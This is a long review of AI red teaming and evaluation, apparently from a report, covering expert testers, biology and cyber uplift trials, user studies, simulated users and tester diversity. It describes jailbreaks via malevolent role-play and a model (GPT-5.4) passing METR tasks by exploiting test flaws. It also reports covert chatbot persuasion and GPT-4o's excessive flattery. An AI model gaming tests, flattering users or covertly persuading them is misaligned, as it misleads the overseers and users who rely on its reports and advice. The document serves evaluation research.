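Thompson seems right that the theorem can't support a hiring policy, but the case for varied reviewers doesn't depend on it. Hong and Page's problem solvers had to improve a single shared solution, whereas people looking for hazards only have to combine their lists. The coverage formula is enough to show when a reviewer who differs from the others adds more than a better one, and it still accounts for ability.

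### Whether AI systems can supply the variety

AI models now do some of this searching themselves. In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts meant to make another model misbehave, and software or another model judges the replies. Thompson remarked that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people would be unlikely to do. Identical copies were absurd in a theory about hiring people, but a developer can run a thousand copies of a model. These copies don't behave identically, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but they all lack whatever the model never learned.

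Suppose a model has 100 hazards and an AI tester can detect only 70 of them, with each run having a 0.3 probability of finding any given one of those 70. Ten runs would find about 68 hazards and a thousand would find 70, but more runs would never find the other 30. Adding a second tester that also cannot detect 30 of the hazards would leave about 9 that neither tester can find if the two sets of 30 are unrelated, but all 30 if the sets are the same.

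*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) is optimistic about such combinations, arguing that a problem which traps one model "might not trap another built or trained differently" and that groups of AI models avoid most of the friction of diverse human teams. The second claim is plausible, but the first needs to be measured. Different models may get stuck on the same problems, because developers train them on much of the same public text and test them on many of the same problems.

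An easier way to get variety is to give one model several personas, such as a nurse, a teenager or a confidence trickster. A persona can change which prompts the model tries, and so raise the chance of finding hazards it could recognise but had overlooked. A persona can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the example above, a model with personas might find the 70 recognisable hazards in fewer runs without finding any of the other 30.

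*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) tested whether distinct roles improve the performance of groups of AI agents, which are models that act on their own to complete a task. The groups already mixed different models and patterns of behaviour. The researchers added roles while keeping the models, behaviour, tasks, number of interactions and pattern of communication the same, and found a small further improvement. They measured performance on shared tasks, not the number of hazards found. Because the groups already mixed models, the result also doesn't show how much roles would help a group of copies of one model, where a developer might be most tempted to use roles as a substitute for real variety.

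## What domain experts contribute

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to red team its leading models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs such a campaign, from choosing the experts to turning their findings into repeatable tests. The company can miss a hazard at any step, including those before testing begins.

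### Choosing the experts

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results and expect the model to have improved in particular areas. Ideally, they also write down what could go wrong in each area, who might cause it and who would suffer. For GPT-4 they prioritised areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 they worried more about misleading and biased images. They then look for experts in the chosen areas, who can suggest other areas to test.

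In 2023 OpenAI recruited a standing group of experts, the Red Teaming Network, so that it wouldn't have to search for new ones before every launch. It listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry to child safety, and didn't require experience with AI. OpenAI paid members and decided who joined and who worked on which model.

The team will miss a hazard at this step if none of its members would recognise it. Including experts from many fields only partly prevents this, since a virologist and a plant disease specialist both count as biologists but would notice very different things. Letting experts suggest new areas helps, but they will probably suggest areas close to their own.

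### Choosing the version of the model

OpenAI then decides which version of the model the experts will see. Ahmad and colleagues describe four options, each with its own drawback.

| Version | What it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restricts it | It is often harder to use and less helpful, so experts may underrate the finished model |
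| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | The released version will behave differently |
| Before release, safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether the surrounding filters work too | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the released product has |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including its tools | The public already has access |

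A chemist who gets a refusal learns that the safeguard works on that wording, but little about what information the model could provide without it. Testing the model without safeguards shows the chemist what it can provide, but not how hard it would be for a member of the public to get that information. OpenAI let outside groups working on biology and cybersecurity test GPT-5 both with and without safeguards. Findings from an early version can also be out of date by the time the developer receives them, which gives it a reason, sometimes a good one, to set them aside.

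### Instructions, interface and records

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it gives experts open-ended instructions. In a more structured campaign, it specifies the field, the kind of attacker to imagine and how to present results. Experts with narrow instructions may not report something odd they notice outside their assignment, but experts with no direction may spend a short engagement rediscovering what the company already knows.

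The interface also affects what experts can find. A chat window shows them what an ordinary user would see. A programming interface lets them send thousands of prompts automatically, though this is of little use to a doctor who can't write code. Some testing platforms display several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps experts notice errors that appear only some of the time.

A simple interface can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute let models process ten times as much text. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. An expert who tries a long task a few times in a chat window could easily conclude that the model can't do it.

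Experts usually record the prompt and the answer, the type of problem, a severity rating and notes explaining the rating. The notes may be the most valuable part, because OpenAI's staff can see that a model recommended a drug but may need a doctor to tell them that the dose would harm someone with kidney disease. Ahmad and colleagues accept that these records will have to change as conversations get longer and models use more tools, because a single prompt and answer no longer show what went wrong.

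### From a finding to a repeatable test

After testing, OpenAI checks whether its existing policies cover each example. If they don't, it must decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers may disagree with the company about what is acceptable, and the company makes the decision, so even a finding that reaches this stage intact may lead to no change.

OpenAI can turn the findings it accepts into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, staff took the testers' prompts on selected problems and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A program based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused the harmful ones or rewritten them well enough. This makes tests easy to repeat, but the generated prompts can copy an expert's wording without reflecting the expert's understanding. For example, if a pharmacist finds that a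 model misses a dangerous combination of two drugs, a hundred rewordings of the question will still test only that combination.

In 2024, testers found that GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from the approved voices.

### Asking experts to judge capability

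Red teaming tests whether someone can get past a safeguard. OpenAI also uses subject-matter expert probing, in which experts try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and judge its abilities in a structured survey.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. Each expert invented a biological scenario and worked through it from beginning to end. They then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where the model gave usable steps and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI included the results in its assessment of both products before release.

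Red teaming and probing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that refuses every dangerous request will do well in red teaming, even if probing shows that it contains enough knowledge to be a serious danger once somebody gets past the refusals. Probing depends more on opinion, though, particularly in the scores for novices, because a biologist can judge an answer directly but has to guess what a beginner would do with it.

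### What clinicians have found

In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that earlier safety tests of medical models relied largely on general benchmarks, and propose separate tests from the viewpoints of a patient, a clinician and a general user. A doctor may find a blunt answer about doses useful, for example, but a patient may not realise that it doesn't apply to them. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), a team made up largely of physicians, studied this problem from the patient's viewpoint in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*.

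*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that red teaming supervised by clinicians has uncovered critical errors that standard tests miss. The paper also criticises most of this work for staying within isolated areas or using only a few prompts.

Clinicians can find faults in the tests as well as in the models. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to make medical models safer, 160 physicians from 14 specialties spent two months reviewing questions and answers. The model failed 6.4% of the items five times, and at least two licensed clinicians then independently examined each of those items. The project removed or rewrote the ones on which the experts couldn't agree. A general tester would probably have counted all of these failures against the model, even where the question was at fault. But the 6.4% doesn't measure how many errors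 only a doctor would catch, and 47% of the physicians were in their first or second year of residency.

### What biologists have found

Biology has better data. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. That score alone does not show that the model could turn beginners into competent virologists.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group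 a sample came from judged the results.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

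The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes, whereas a trained biologist can discard a bad suggestion and ask a better question. This plausibly explains why the models' high scores on questions written by experts didn't lead to similar success for beginners who used them.

Specialists later reviewed the participants' conversations. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that advice from 2026 models was more accurate, which makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice could achieve today.

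### A specialist test of a developer's risk rating

An outside expert can also check a danger that the developer has already identified. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level of ability. It gave the rating to the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at launch.

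The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network it had built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier simulations contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none and followed many good security practices. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never succeeded. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the institute concluded the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

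This is good evidence for the rating, because the institute designed its own test instead of repeating one of OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp rise in ability, although that model failed all of the company's hardest challenges. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders responded to the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so its result is weak evidence of what the public can do with the released product.

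Even specialists had underestimated the models. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the test to "hold for a lot longer".

### What experts can misjudge

In the laboratory trial, the experts erred in the other direction, overestimating how many novices would succeed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), before the results came out, what share of novices would complete the core tasks. The median virologist expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with AI. The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results of 6.6% and 5.2%. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

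The virologists expected AI to add ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight. The virologists' larger mistake was about how well beginners would do without AI. People who have done a procedure for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the other forecasters wasn't statistically significant, so this is more a warning than a firm result. It still matters for expert probing, because anyone scoring how much a model would help a novice needs to know what the novice could do alone.

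A developer could deal with this by watching real novices use the model, but that takes time. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the trial, which then ran for eight weeks, during which developers launched four new leading models. The proposed solution is to run such trials about twice a year and use them to check the faster tests. This would work only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

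Members of OpenAI's network might work as little as five hours in a year. That may be enough for a specialist to catch an obvious mistake, but it is far too short to reveal a problem that develops over weeks of use. OpenAI planned to favour new perspectives in later campaigns, which should reveal more problems than inviting the same people back. Experts who fall out with the company could also lose early access to its models, which Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge can give them an advantage in their own research or business.

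### Whether experts are still needed

Models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so a developer might reasonably ask what an expert can still add. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on difficult written and computer-based biology problems, with no laboratory work. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than novices with AI.

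The comparison was a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and only ten novices did the written and multiple-choice tasks. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that human experts are losing the ability to judge reliably how well a model has performed, which would matter even if the gap were smaller. Expert probing relies on this judgement, and an expert who marks an answer as dangerous nonsense may be wrong.

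That is less of a problem for experts who build tests together than for a single expert giving an opinion. The test on which a model beat 94% of virologists used questions that other experts wrote and answers they had time to check. The British institute's specialists took five months to design, build and secure their simulated network. They didn't need to be better hackers than the models, because anyone who knows the network can verify whether an attacker has got in. Medical advice is harder to check, because a bad recommendation may look reasonable until it harms a patient.

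People also have to check whether an apparent success is real. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had passed some of them by exploiting flaws in the test. Once METR stopped counting those as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI's playbook now recommends that evaluators look for this kind of cheating in every assessment.

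Experts also help decide what to test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, partly because existing tests often used the tidy charts and images that scientists select for publication. Real laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations. A person or model relying only on published papers may not account for what those papers leave out.

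A developer could use one model to review another's advice, and for many routine errors this will probably be cheaper and better than hiring an expert. It is riskier where both models learned the same mistake. In Anthropic's crop disease exercise, it took specialists to notice a problem that the model's answers had left out. As models improve, they will leave fewer such gaps, but finding the rest will probably take a more specialised expert.

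## What specialists in human-computer interaction contribute

Specialists in human-computer interaction study how people use computers in practice, and the usability research described earlier comes from their field. They look for hazards in how people interact with a model, which someone who only reads the model's answers could easily miss. For example, a doctor can tell whether a model's advice is correct, but not whether a frightened patient would have asked the right question, read the whole answer or acted on it.

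### Hazards that single answers don't show

Testers often check a model's answers one at a time. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this misses some harmful behaviour. A pattern that is harmless in a single answer may do damage when repeated over a long conversation. Other behaviour appears only after several exchanges. For example, models tend to express feelings or friendship more as a conversation goes on than in their first reply.

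Even a complete transcript may not show whether a model caused harm, because the harm lies in what happens to the user. A tester can label a reply as manipulative, but has to study the user's decisions to learn whether the manipulation worked.

One such hazard is overreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. A model's accuracy doesn't determine how often either happens, and a warning that makes people suspicious of everything may reduce overreliance but increase under-reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people usually overrely without meaning to, because their trust doesn't match what the system can do.

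Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling a need for it and distress when separated from it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a questionnaire to measure roughly this. Such questionnaires are imperfect. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of being dependent didn't match some existing measures, particularly those based on time spent.

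### Ways of studying users

| Method | What researchers do | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | Work through typical tasks themselves, without users | Confusing wording, warnings that are easy to miss | They have to guess how users will behave |
| Observed use | Watch people, or read their conversations and comments | Incomplete questions, misreadings, unexpected uses | It seldom shows what caused the outcome |
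| Randomised experiment | Assign people by chance to different models, or to none | Effects on decisions, beliefs and well-being | People may behave differently in an experiment |
| Analysis of long-term use | Follow the same people or accounts for weeks or months | Changing habits, growing dependence, unusual groups of users | People who change may have done so anyway |

Inspection requires the fewest resources of these methods, and a developer can do it before launch. In a cognitive walkthrough, for instance, a specialist goes through a task and asks at each step whether a newcomer would know what to do next. Studies of the evaluator effect showed that inspectors often disagree about what they find.

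Observing users can correct a developer's interpretation of its data. *MonitrLLM* (2026) compared records of conversations with the users' own judgements of them. Failed conversations contained about six user messages on average and successful ones about three, so a developer that took long conversations as a sign of interest would sometimes mistake struggling users for interested ones. Some transcripts looked successful even though the user had found the model unreliable.

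In longer studies, the results can depend on who stays. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked 331 chatbot users twice to describe their relationship with the chatbot. The number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217, but the comparison left out anyone who had stopped using chatbots in between.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose making such studies a regular part of AI evaluation. Evaluators would begin by identifying what people want from a model and how they use it, since a person who hands over a whole task faces different hazards from one who asks for suggestions. They would then describe how a particular model behaviour might affect people, and measure its effect on users' beliefs, feelings, actions or finished work. Finally, they would decide whether the question calls for live participants, existing conversations or simulated users. The paper offers a research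 plan and no evidence that the approach finds more hazards, but several later studies have done much of what it recommends.

### The Oxford experiment on medical advice

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help members of the public with medical decisions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly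 to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They were worse at identifying the condition than people who used search engines, who succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. A test of the models alone has no control group, so it can't show whether the product leaves people better off.

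The models nearly always recognised the condition when given the whole scenario, so most of the failures to identify it arose in the conversation. Even working alone, they chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time, a separate weakness that a doctor could have found without any users.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people often didn't know what information to give, that small differences in wording produced very different answers, and that many answers mixed good advice with bad. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o. One reported suddenly having "the worst headache ever", and the model advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Following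 that advice could have been fatal. Participants also sometimes under-relied on the model by ignoring a correct diagnosis.

The participants acted out a written scenario and weren't ill themselves. A real patient can notice and report symptoms that no scenario mentions, but may also be in pain or afraid. The researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, so the experiment measures the overall failure much better than the share due to each cause.

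### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on whether people become emotionally attached to ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

The first study examined more than three million real conversations. To protect users' privacy, automated classifiers searched the text for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names, and no person read it. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most rarely or never showed any given sign. In the top tenth of users the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

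Averages can hide a group like this, and so can small samples. If one user in a thousand were becoming dependent, a trial with 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including none of them. Among the 400 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, there would be 400,000.

Conversation records couldn't show whether ChatGPT had caused any of this, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. The second study was therefore a randomised trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

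On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Fang and colleagues caution that every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. However, participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, so this is a correlation. It was also fairly weak, with time spent accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed.

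The two studies were more informative together than either was alone. In a preliminary sample of real conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text, which could suggest that voice makes people attached. But in the trial, people assigned to voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people assigned to text, after allowing for time spent, although the advantage faded with heavy use. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice.

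*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about cause. Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute adjusted a model's inner workings to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Participants with the relationship-seeking versions nevertheless felt sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their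 psychological or social health.

A developer that relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people wanted warmth. Developers often train models on ratings of short conversations, and this practice may also help explain the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### A feared hazard that shrank

User studies can also show that a hazard is smaller than people thought. Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's political views in a single conversation, which raises the fear that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to influence millions of users. In most of these experiments, though, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot set up to persuade them.

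In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

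The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by one point, which was within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert persuasion had a statistically significant effect, but it was about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. This only partly explains its weaker effect, because even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter. Users of the covert chatbot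 rated it as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues studied one issue and deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions. A company could retrain its model to be more persuasive, and even a small shift could matter in a close election. So the study doesn't rule out the hazard, but it shows that the earlier results are a poor estimate of its size. Those earlier experiments also used real people, but that isn't enough if an experiment forces people into conversations they would rarely have had.

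### Slow, costly and soon out of date

The OpenAI and MIT trial lasted four weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, which is longer than developers usually have before a release. Paying participants $100 each cost about $98,000. The Oxford team tested models from late 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released much better ones. The 34.5% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how people would do with a chatbot today.

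The experiment's findings about people should last longer. Patients will still leave out facts when they don't know which ones matter, though a better model could ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do. In July 2026, three models were each given four scripted cases that opened with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In nine of the twelve combinations of model and case, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked the vomiting patient straight away about long-term illness or medication, although this patient was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection.

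A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the early advice in all twelve combinations, but only one model then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. Because the four cases were written to expose a problem, they can't show how common it is. They suggest that the weakness persists in models newer than those in the Oxford experiment, and that knowing about it gave researchers an easy partial remedy to try.

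Ibrahim and colleagues offer another answer to the objection about speed. Once an experiment has established that a behaviour harms people, testers can check each new model for it automatically. This saves much time, but someone has to repeat the experiment occasionally, as with the laboratory trials of novices. A developer can also analyse conversations on its own service quickly and cheaply, but only after releasing the model. Large studies can also be quick. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants in June 2026 and had written up the results by late November.

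### Simulated users

A developer can have one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. This costs little, takes hours instead of months and exposes nobody to harm, which makes it attractive for studying children or people in distress. It is useful only if the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. They combined several measures of behaviour, outcomes and feedback into a score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. As a result, the assistant looked more successful than it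 was with people.

These faults would hide the problem in the Oxford experiment, where people didn't know what to tell the model. Simulated users also write longer messages. In tests of a search assistant, *AutoSim* (2026) found that they averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that rewriting the simulated users' instructions didn't make them behave realistically.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the assistant's success rate varied from 67% to 76%. On tasks of moderate difficulty, the assistant succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but only 39% of the time with Americans. The match between simulated and human customers was worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

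In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce, with simulated users, an experiment on overreliance in which people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the matter up. The closest simulator's rates of reliance were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its predictions of how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics were off by 8.3 points, whereas an assumption of no difference would have been off by 4.6. Newer models may do better than the fairly old open ones Wang and Hu used, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated users.

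Simulation has done better on narrower tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users ranked AI assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing much as people did. Researchers can also correct for known faults in simulations. In some of their tests, Hua and colleagues used a simulated patient that gave short replies and answered only what the model asked, so a model that didn't ask about diabetes wouldn't learn of it. A developer could reasonably use simulations like these to catch obvious failures in each new version. Before developers could rely on a simulation of how loneliness or dependence develops over a month, it would have to match the results of human trials, and researchers have completed only a few of those.

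## How testers' language, culture and background change what they find

Testers with different backgrounds can reach different conclusions about the same model for two reasons. They may try different prompts, so one never sees a harmful answer that another found. They may also see the same answer and disagree about whether it is harmful. A more varied group of testers can help with the first problem but makes the second harder. The coverage formula leaves out the second problem because it assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a hazard.

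### Who the early testers were

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red teaming studies. Anthropic paid 324 people in the US, most of them from an online marketplace for small jobs, to make its models behave badly. They made almost 39,000 attempts, and about 50 people made some 80% of them. Of the 115 who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None gave an age under 25, and 106 had no disability.

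Ganguli and colleagues knew that the workers had missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned from computer code, but none of the workers tried to make them write a malicious program. Anthropic's staff got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack that doesn't appear in the workers' data. These gaps probably have more to do with expertise and instructions than with age or ethnicity. Such a team could also have missed insults that mainly Hispanic or disabled people would recognise, but Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check because they collected the attacks anonymously and couldn't match them to the survey.

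Professional teams can have similar gaps. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics.

### Whether different people try different things

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, studied this question in *STAR* (January 2024). They recruited 225 people in the US to attack a chatbot and 286 to judge the results, with many doing both. A program randomly generated each tester's assignment, which specified a rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the assignment also named a race, a gender or a combination of the two to target. Testers chose the topic of conversation themselves.

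Weidinger and colleagues sorted these conversations by theme, along with samples from three other sources: Anthropic's study, a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, and real conversations in which users had reported a problem. These are the shares for five of the twenty themes:

| Theme | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Reported by real users |
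|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

Each set of testers focused on a different area, and all of them neglected the ordinary advice that made up nearly a third of real users' reports. The testers' backgrounds may have contributed, but the models and instructions also differed. In STAR, the instructions clearly mattered, since they directed many testers to look for racism and sexism.

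STAR also tested this more directly by having members of the targeted group carry out about half of the attacks on each group and outsiders carry out the rest. Members made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that outsiders can search for well-known American stereotypes when told to, but weak evidence about whether they would have thought to look, since they were told what to look for.

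Testers may overlook less familiar prejudices that aren't aimed at them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on. They argue that outsiders may miss this prejudice because it passes for a fair judgement of merit. The participants had 45 minutes each to get popular chatbots to express it, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Many attempts drew on their own lives. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, asked the model to play a parent gossiping about a tutor after an interview. The study had no group of outsiders doing the same task, so it can't show how many of these attacks other people would have missed.

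The work was also hard on the participants. Their distress rose sharply and their regard for their own group fell, although their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions. Even so, 14 of the 20 said they would have liked more time.

A developer might prefer to spare people this by having a model imitate them. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that an automated red teaming system using the personas of expert testers succeeded about 45% more often than the same kind of system without personas. Personas of ordinary users produced more varied prompts but fewer successes. The paper warns that the personas could themselves be stereotypical, which is a drawback when testing for stereotypes.

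### Contests open to the public

Public contests let in people a developer would never have thought to invite, and give them permission to attack the models, which uninvited testers often lack. At DEF CON, participants tested eight models from leading developers. In the sample Weidinger and colleagues analysed, the most common themes were the models' training and refusals, personal data, and passwords.

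*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in late 2024 with NIST, the US standards agency. Any adult living in the US could enter, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose participants for a second exercise, at a security conference, from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say this still produced a team from many backgrounds and disciplines. But selecting by score favours people who are good at the organisers' tasks, and someone who notices a hazard outside those tasks may score nothing.

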